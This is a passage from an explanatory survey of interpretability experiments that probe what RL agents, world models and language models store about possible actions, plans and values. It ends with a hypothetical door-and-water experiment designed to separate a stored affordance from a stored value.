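This score is used because small errors on the board can have large consequences. A position with one king missing has over 98% of its squares right, but no one can play chess from it. Similarly, a floor plan missing only the storeroom door would look almost correct but be useless to someone who wanted the water inside.

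For sequences of four moves, average precision fell from about 0.6 in the shortest games, with five moves played, to about 0.015 in longer games of up to 50 moves. If the chance of success is the same at every move, these figures correspond to 88% and 35% per move. As games got longer, the score agreed less with an ordinary count of wrong characters. Harang and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do much better. The measure covers what a player can do from a position but not which moves are good.

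### Plans in Sokoban and destinations in mazes

Unlike Othello networks, which predict moves, a control agent has to choose them. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent with a recurrent network that processes each image several times before it acts. The agent learned from rewards alone and has no separate planning module.

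Their linear probes decoded the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square, if at all, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Together these form a plan, which develops over repeated passes through the network. During training, the plan emerged at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra passes. In levels with a short route and a long one, the researchers edited the activations to mark the long route, and the agent often took it, which shows that these features influence its actions. But because the features encode a plan for one arrangement of targets, they are of little use for another.

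Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found how the same kind of agent forms its plans. Certain channels of the network hold the future pushes, and the connections between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position. These connections extend a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where the plan meets an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and remove the last few steps, so another route can develop. This agent has part of a transition model in its weights and a plan in its activations. The transition model doesn't depend on where the targets are, so it could serve any goal that involves pushing boxes, but a probe designed to detect only plans would miss it.

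Experiments with a maze agent came closer to changing the goal itself. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent to find a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner. Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2023) tested the agent in mazes where the cheese was elsewhere, and it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found 11 channels in its network that track the cheese's position. When they raised one channel's activation at another square, the agent often went to that square instead, without retraining.

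These channels represent a destination, not an affordance or an expected reward. The agent still found its way round the walls to the new square, so its ability to navigate was at least partly separate from where it was heading. Control was incomplete, though. Several channels carried the same information, and squares on the way to the corner were easier to set as destinations than others. The edits changed only where the agent headed, so they don't show whether it could pursue a different kind of object or avoid a square, or how strongly an earlier goal persists after training on a new one.

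### What world models record and leave out

Unlike a Sokoban or maze agent, which has to choose actions, a separate world model only has to predict their results. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two models that predict the images of Atari games. IRIS is a transformer that predicts compressed pieces of the next image, and DIAMOND generates the image by gradually removing noise. The probe scores are R² values, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

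In Breakout, linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and its vertical position with an R² of 0.58 and 0.57. They predicted the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly. A probe on the raw pixels could also predict the paddle's position and the score, but it failed completely on the ball, so only the ball result is clear evidence that the models had organised the information.

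Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions, and larger shifts changed its predictions more. This is weaker evidence than the Othello edits because a large enough shift in any direction could disturb the predictions. Zhang doesn't report comparing these shifts with ones in random directions or testing whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. All the probed facts also matter for playing the games, so the experiment can't separate general knowledge from knowledge that serves the reward.

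A better test is to probe for something irrelevant to the task. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) added moving distractors to videos of people controlling robots. In PushT, the distractors were a dot and a bar, and in the other tasks they were two wobbling boxes larger than the objects to be handled. One of the models was a version of Dreamer that learned to reconstruct images and imitate the recorded actions. Another was LeWM, the joint-embedding model from *LeWorldModel* (2026), which predicts only future latent states. The table gives the R² of linear probes.

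| Task | Dreamer: robot and objects | Dreamer: distractors | LeWM: robot and objects | LeWM: distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PushT | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Lift | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Can | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Square | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Learning to reconstruct images didn't guarantee that Dreamer's latent state kept irrelevant details in a form a linear probe could read. In Lift, the probe read the distractors better than the objects that mattered, but in the other three tasks it could barely read them at all. Lift, Can and Square all used the same kind of boxes, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Another reconstructing model, which used a pretrained image compressor, kept the distractors in all four tasks, with an R² between 0.61 and 0.86. LeWM dropped them in all four, although its training used no reward or goal.

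Hegde and colleagues then trained a model like LeWM to also predict the demonstrators' actions. The R² for the robot and objects rose in every task, for example from 0.54 to 0.81 in PushT, while the R² for the distractors stayed at 0. This resembles the effect of fine-tuning on Li and colleagues' language models. However, the new model also learned to infer earlier states and the actions between them, so imitation may not be the only cause. Distractors are an imperfect stand-in for the knowledge that a new goal requires, because the robot can't do anything with a wobbling box in the background, whereas an agent that has only fetched apples could at any time open the door to the water.

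Some models do record where an agent could go. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) describes a robot navigation policy that also predicts its own future latent states. Decoders recovered free space and the layout of objects more accurately from the state it predicted for 0.4 seconds ahead than from the features that any of four pretrained vision models computed from the real future image. Free space is an affordance that a robot needs to reach most destinations. The robot collided in 13% of episodes, compared with 18% for a version trained without these predictions. But this comparison changed the policy's training, not its stored representation, so it doesn't establish that the robot uses the decoded free space to steer.

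All these probes decode a situation, but to plan for a new goal, an agent also needs to predict correctly what its actions lead to. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested both decoding and prediction in DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The probes' position errors were at most 7% of the chance level in most cases, and their velocity errors were 3% to 22%.

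To test the dynamics, they let each model simulate a recorded sequence of actions and compared the predicted latent state ẑ_H after H steps with the latent state z_H that the encoder computed from the real observations:

LRC(H) = R²( z_H, ẑ_H )

A model that follows the environment exactly has a latent rollout consistency (LRC) of 1 at every H. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards despite very low LRC. When the models learned from images, their predictions for the pole diverged from its true path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks compensate for these errors, since they can store task-specific predictions. If so, the agents' success depends on knowledge tied to the old reward, and a planner that used only their dynamics for a new goal would do badly, but the study didn't test a new goal.

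They also showed why a probe can't detect this problem. When they added noise to a perfect simulator's predictions but left its record of the present intact, the probes' R² stayed at 1 while the rewards fell.

Probe accuracy can also fail to predict how well a model plans toward goal images. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working variants of LeWM on PushT. Linear probes read the state with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90 in all four, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. *LeWorldModel* reports that in a two-room task, LeWM matched or beat the planner PLDM on every probe but planned worse.

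### Maps that language models build but don't use

A network can also contain correct information that it doesn't use. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) placed the names of fruits on a grid and gave language models a random walk across it, as a list of 48 to 80 names. The models then saw a few examples of the task, such as "lime" leading to "fig", and had to name the fruit two steps to the right. Earlier work had found that models build an internal map of the grid from such a walk but still fail at the task.

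The models improved when their prompt also included complete solved examples from other grids, with the fruits in different places. For three Qwen3 models, Matsutani and colleagues trained linear probes to project each fruit's activations to a point, usually in two dimensions, so that neighbours on the grid lay close together. The probes recovered the grid equally well with 0 to 32 solved examples, so the improvement didn't come from a better map of the grid.

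They then erased the map from the activations. After each erasure they trained a new probe on what was left and erased what it found, because the network may hold copies of the information or restore it in later layers. For comparison, they removed random parts of the activations of the same size. Erasing the map lowered the probability of the right answer more than random removal did, and the difference was larger when the prompt included solved examples. The examples therefore led the models to rely more on a map they had already built. Probes trained on prompts with solved examples also failed on prompts without them, so the examples had moved the map to different directions in the activations.

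This is one possible reason an agent may fail at a new goal even though it has the necessary information. Matsutani and colleagues caution that use of the map accounts for only part of the improvement, because the solved examples also teach shortcuts such as eliminating unlikely answers. The grid's layout determines where one can go, so it is closer to an affordance than to a value. But every intervention used the same task, two steps to the right, so the results don't show whether a model that has learned to use the map for one instruction would also use it for another.

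The same paper reports that solved examples from other games helped models name legal moves in Othello. The test measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether they also relied more on an internal representation of the board.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) made a language agent's memory readable by design. It replaced the full record of what the agent had seen and done, which the agent normally receives, with a short state. A program updates this state at each step from the previous state, the latest action and the new observation. A search looked for programs that preserved at least 90% of the agent's original success rate with as little text as possible. The search ran separately for each of ten task families in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the text games described earlier.

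The programs kept different information for different goals. When the goal was to put an object somewhere, the state recorded the agent's location, the places it had searched, the target's location, what the agent was holding and the current phase of the task. For other household tasks it recorded whether an object was clean, hot or cool, and for ScienceWorld it recorded details such as the developmental stage of a living thing or the settings of a device. The amount of text the agent received fell by 71% when it had to put an object somewhere, but by only 7% when it had to find two objects. Averaged over all the tasks and three runs, success did not fall systematically.

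The agent used most of what the programs kept. Hiding a group of fields significantly lowered the agent's success for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36 percentage points. But an agent that keeps only the state for one task would have to search again for much of what another task requires. Chittepu and colleagues tested each program on new instances of its own family of tasks, so they didn't measure this extra searching. Their search also rewarded brevity directly, and a neural network under less pressure to be brief might keep more.

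### How far the evidence reaches

Individual experiments found representations of possible actions, plans or destinations, but none of the interventions isolated a representation of expected reward. Only the maze experiment redirected an agent by editing its activations and then observed whether its other abilities still worked.

| System | What researchers decoded | What they altered | Kind of knowledge | Did the goal vary? |
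| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models arranging objects (Li and colleagues) | Nearby objects, next object and its direction | Nothing | Affordances within reach, and plans | Target arrangements did, but not the kind of task |
| Othello networks | The board | Colours of discs, which changed the predicted moves | What can happen | No |
| Karvonen's chess model | The board and the players' skill | Both, which changed its moves and its win rate | What can happen, and how well people play | No |
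| Sokoban agents | Future steps and pushes | The planned route, which the agent often followed | Plans, with part of a transition model in the weights | Positions of targets did, but not the objective |
| Maze agent | Position of the cheese | The destination, with partial success | What the agent heads for | Yes, but only by place |
| IRIS and DIAMOND (Zhang) | Ball, paddle and score | IRIS's activations, which changed its predictions | The current situation | No |
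| Dreamer and LeWM (Hegde and colleagues) | Robot, objects and sometimes distractors | Nothing | The current situation | No |
| DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider) | Positions and, less accurately, velocities | Nothing inside these models | The current situation | No |
| Language models on a grid (Matsutani and colleagues) | Which fruits are neighbours | The map, whose removal hurt more after solved examples | What leads where | No |
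| Language agents with programmed memory (Chittepu and colleagues) | Nothing, since the state is readable text | Groups of fields, most of which the agent needed | Facts chosen for one family of tasks | Across programs, but not for any one program |

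## Which experiment would tell a stored affordance from a stored value?

In ordinary training, possible actions and valuable actions tend to occur together, so a probe trained to detect one may detect the other. Suppose a storeroom door opens in half of all buildings and is locked in the rest, and an agent trains only to fetch water. The action "open" is worth 1 if the door opens and 0 if it is locked. A probe for "the door can open" and a probe for "opening the door is valuable" would therefore be trained on the same labels and learn the same thing.

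The affordance and value labels no longer match when the goal changes. If the goal is the apple, "open" is worth 0 when the door opens and 0.81 when it is locked, as with the jammed door. Experimenters can test for this difference in an agent's behaviour or its activations.

### Changing the reward or the path

Psychologists developed the behavioural tests for people. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad, Russek and colleagues showed 58 participants two sequences of three pictures, with a reward at the end of each sequence. The participants then saw the sequences from the middle pictures onwards. In reward revaluation, the rewards after the two final pictures were swapped. In transition revaluation, each middle picture now led to the other sequence's final picture. Both changes had the same effect on the value of the first pictures. The participants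 then said which first picture they preferred, without having seen either since the change.

An agent with only stored values fails both tests, and an agent with a full model passes both. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers traditionally used both tests to measure model-based learning. But an agent with a successor representation passes only reward revaluation. It fails the other test because it still expects the old final pictures.

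Participants adjusted their preferences after both reward and transition revaluation, but more after reward revaluation. They also took longer to answer after transition revaluation. Momennejad and colleagues explain these results as a mixture of successor predictions and planning.

A second experiment tested whether people plan with a full model but learn new rewards faster than new paths. In it, 88 participants chose routes through a castle. In the "policy revaluation" condition, the final room that had held the smallest reward now held the largest, which changed the best action in an earlier room. Successor predictions for the old policy fail here even though only a reward changed. The odds that a participant switched to the better first action were about half as high after policy or transition revaluation as after reward revaluation.

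For an agent in the hall that has always fetched apples, the switch to water is a policy revaluation, because the best action in the storeroom changes from "back" to "open". The table shows what agents should do if they have learned about a change further along but haven't returned to the start.

| What the agent has stored | Reward revaluation | Policy revaluation | Transition revaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
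| Values | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor features for the old policy | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Successor features for a random policy | Usually passes | Often passes | Fails |
| Full model | Passes | Passes | Passes |

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 520 people. Their choices could not be explained by ordinary value learning, planning or a mixture of the two. Successor predictions for a random policy could explain them, but so could a full model that learns rewards faster than transitions, so the sceptic's explanation remains possible.

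Their simulations also showed that the table's predictions depend on the task. Agents with a successor representation produced the expected pattern only when they discounted later rewards heavily. With weak discounting, they failed every kind of revaluation. An experimenter therefore needs to simulate each hypothesis in the actual task before interpreting the results.

An agent can also fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. PlaNet and DreamerV2, for example, failed the Local Change Adaptation test because of how they managed their memory.

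### Checking what a probe has learned

Tests on activations have a different problem, because a probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language network. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

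A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. The difference, called selectivity, was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a network looks most informative. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity.

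In the building, a control task could give each wallpaper pattern a fixed random label, "opens" or "locked". If a probe scores 95% on the real doors and 60% on the wallpaper labels, its selectivity is 35 points. If it scores 90% on the wallpaper labels instead, its success with the doors is weak evidence of what the agent has stored.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe scored 74% on random parts of speech, which made it look unselective, but another test in the paper suggested it was selective. The paper suggests that the activations may help the probe predict the random labels.

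A second control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among similar situations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on language models' hidden states at successive positions in a chain of reasoning. Because earlier positions had a higher success rate, a probe could do well from position alone. The paper therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled within each position, and all 50 main probes did better than these controls. A researcher studying the door could likewise shuffle labels among activations from the same room and time step.

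Neither control separates possibility from value, since the agent may encode both. To separate them, a researcher can train a probe under one goal and test it under another. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) did something similar with robot policies that take images and instructions. A probe for how well an attempt was going reached an R² of about 0.55 on tasks absent from the probe's training. It could also rank situations from the same task and time step, so it wasn't relying only on differences in task or time. The paper does not call this signal a true value function.

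Transfer between datasets is weaker evidence if the goal stays the same. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on one set of maths problems and used it to guide a language model's search on another set. Accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 90.7% without the search. But the goal in both sets was a correct answer.

When a new goal changes what an action is worth, such as opening a door, the output of a probe for value should change, but the output of a probe for whether the action is possible should stay the same under every goal.

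### Testing sequences of actions

Researchers can also test for stored possibilities through a model's predictions, but checking single steps isn't enough. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A model that always gives every column the same probability predicts a legal move in over 99% of positions, although it stores nothing about the board.

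They therefore test longer sequences in two ways. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states, q₁ and q₂, and looks at the boundary between them:

B(q₁, q₂) = the shortest sequences that are possible from q₁ but not from q₂

Distinction recall is the share of this boundary that the model gets right, meaning it allows the sequence after the first history and rules it out after the second. Distinction precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is correct. Suppose the agent can walk back to the hall from the water room but can't climb out of a pit. The agent can open the door whether the water room or the pit is behind it, so only "open, then return" distinguishes the two buildings.

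Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi routes through Manhattan. Some routes were the shortest between two points, some were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some were random walks. The last column of the table shows how often the model still gave a valid route when a random turn replaced its choice at one step in ten.

| Training routes | Valid next turn | Probe for location | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid route with detours |
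| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

All three models looked excellent on next turns and on the probe, but the two trained on purposeful routes had learned little that they could use after a detour. This resembles the difference between learning good actions and learning possible ones. The random-walk model had three times as many training routes as the second model and about 30 times as many as the first, which may explain part of its lead. But the second model did no better than the first with detours, even though it was as large as the random-walk model and had about ten times as many routes as the first.

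The tests gave similar results for language models solving seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression precision of only 0.21, and the highest precision among the eight models was 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the method requires a world with known states and deterministic rules.

A second method tests what a network uses when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave each state a random label, fine-tuned a network on a few examples, and examined its predictions for other examples. They repeated this with many sets of labels and calculated two scores:

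R-IB = Pr( same prediction | same state )

D-IB = Pr( different predictions | different states )

IB stands for inductive bias, the kind of pattern a network tends to learn from limited data. A network that always makes the same prediction gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0, so both scores are needed.

Five types of network pretrained to predict Othello moves had an R-IB between 0.56 and 0.70 and a D-IB between 0.61 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The pretrained transformer had about the same R-IB as an untrained one and a lower D-IB. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. A network fine-tuned to reproduce the board often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

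So these networks carried over the immediate affordances better than the full board. Those affordances were too coarse for some new tasks, such as deciding which colour has more discs. Networks with better scores did better on such tasks. Other researchers had used probes to read the whole board from Othello networks, but Vafa and colleagues point out that a standard probe can't show which of several readable descriptions a network uses.

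A version of the method applied to planetary orbits gave a similar result. A transformer predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. But when it was fine-tuned to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a different, incorrect law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems.

### A combined experiment

These methods could form one experiment in the apple-and-water building. All the numbers below are invented or calculated for this example.

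The agent has a memory and receives the goal as an input. Under the apple goal, the apple is worth 1 and water is worth 0. Under the water goal, water is worth 1 and the apple 0.5, so the agent still has a reason to go left if the door is locked. Each episode starts with a recorded walk from the hall to the storeroom and back, in which someone tries the door. It opens in half of the buildings under each goal. The agent then chooses its own actions, starting in the hall. With γ = 0.9, its options have these values:

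| Goal | Door | Left | Right | Best first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | Opens | 1 | 0.81 | Left |
| Apple | Locked | 1 | 0.81 | Left |
| Water | Opens | 0.5 | 0.9 | Right |
| Water | Locked | 0.5 | 0.405 | Left |

The agent trains on both goals, but the goal never changes within an episode. For the test, the researcher freezes the network, shows it the walk under the apple goal, and then switches the goal input to water. To choose well, the agent must have remembered something about the door that was useless to it during the walk.

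The researcher also trains a probe to read the door's state from the model's activations after walks under the water goal, and tests it after walks under the apple goal. The researcher then edits the activations after a walk under the apple goal so that the probe's output changes from "opens" to "locked", and switches the goal to water.

| What the agent keeps after the apple walk | Water-trained probe | Effect of the edit on the first move | First move without the edit |
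| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The door's state, usable for either goal | About 95% | Changes from right to left | Right if the door opens, left if it is locked |
| The door's state, but unused after the switch | About 95% | None | The same in both kinds of building |
| Values of its next moves for the apple goal | About 50% | None | The same in both kinds of building |
| Values of its next moves for both goals | About 95% | Changes from right to left | Right if the door opens, left if it is locked |

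The first and last rows make the same predictions because, with these two goals, the water values show whether the door opens. Adding buildings where the door opens onto a pit can make the predictions differ. From the hall, a pit and a locked door give the same values under both goals: 1 and 0.81 for apples, and 0.5 and 0.405 for water. An agent that stores only these values can't distinguish a pit from a locked door, so a new probe trained to tell them apart would score about 50%. A higher score would mean that the agent stores more than the values of its next moves. The distinction would matter less with enough varied goals, because the values for all of them can determine the dynamics.

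Edits can also separate possibility from preference. Suppose the agent is a language model that can answer whether the door opens. If the goal is still the apple, changing the stored door state should change this answer but not the first move, which is left either way. If the door opens, changing the stored goal to water should change the first move to right but not the answer about the door. An edit that always changes both the answer and the move may have altered a mixture of door state and goal, or it may have disrupted the network. Edits of the same size in random directions can help rule out disruption. If the agent can't answer questions, the test needs an added predictor and is less convincing, because the predictor may read the same activations as the probe.

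### Reading a score of 95% and 55%

Suppose the probe scores 95% on new walks under the water goal, the goal it was trained on, but 55% on walks under the apple goal. Half of the doors are locked, so guessing would score 50%. With 200 apple walks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so 55% could easily be chance. With 2,000 walks, the standard error is 1.1 points, so the probe has probably found a weak signal.

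Either way, the 95% isn't good evidence that the agent stores the door's state independently of its goal. The probe may have picked up the value of going right, or the plan to go right, both of which depend on the door only when the goal is water. Or the agent may store the door's state along a different direction in its activations for each goal. Training a new probe on apple walks can check this. If it scores 94%, the door's state is there in another form. If it scores 56%, the door's state is barely readable with a linear probe, but a more complex probe might still find it.

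Pausing the walk in the storeroom would give a more specific test. Under the water goal, "open" is worth 1 if the door opens and 0.405 if it is locked. Under the apple goal, it is worth 0 if the door opens and 0.81 if it is locked, so the order reverses. A probe that reads the value of "open" would therefore be wrong about most doors under the apple goal and might score 5% instead of 50%.

### What could still mislead the researcher

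If the network mixes the goal into its latent state, the probe may detect the goal instead of the door's state. For example, if the door opened in 80% of the water walks and 20% of the apple walks, a probe trained on both could score 80% by predicting "opens" for water and "locked" for apples, without any information about the door. Locking the door equally often for both goals reduces that score to 50%. A complex probe could also infer the door's state by combining the goal with a stored value, so training the probe under one goal at a time is safer.

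The recorded walk controls for differences in exploration, since an agent fetching apples would rarely try the door on its own. Latent learning in animals raises the same problem, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* studies how it depends on the animal's behaviour. A comparison of training methods should also use networks of the same size. Chen and colleagues gave their quotient model, world model and successor features the same architecture and 20,000 training states each, so differences in the results reflect what each model learned to predict.

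Learning after the goal changes can look like transfer. The agent's first move is the most informative, because the agent may have seen something new by the second. Musial and colleagues ended their test trials before participants could see whether they had chosen the best path. Even without new experience, an agent may learn by replaying old experience, a process that *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* investigates in people. An agent that stores only values in its network could use replay to update them before its first move. The useful information would then have been in its replay memory, not in the latent state that the researcher was probing.

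If the agent needs some training to understand the new goal, the researcher can compare it with a second agent whose recorded walk leaves out the attempt to open the door.
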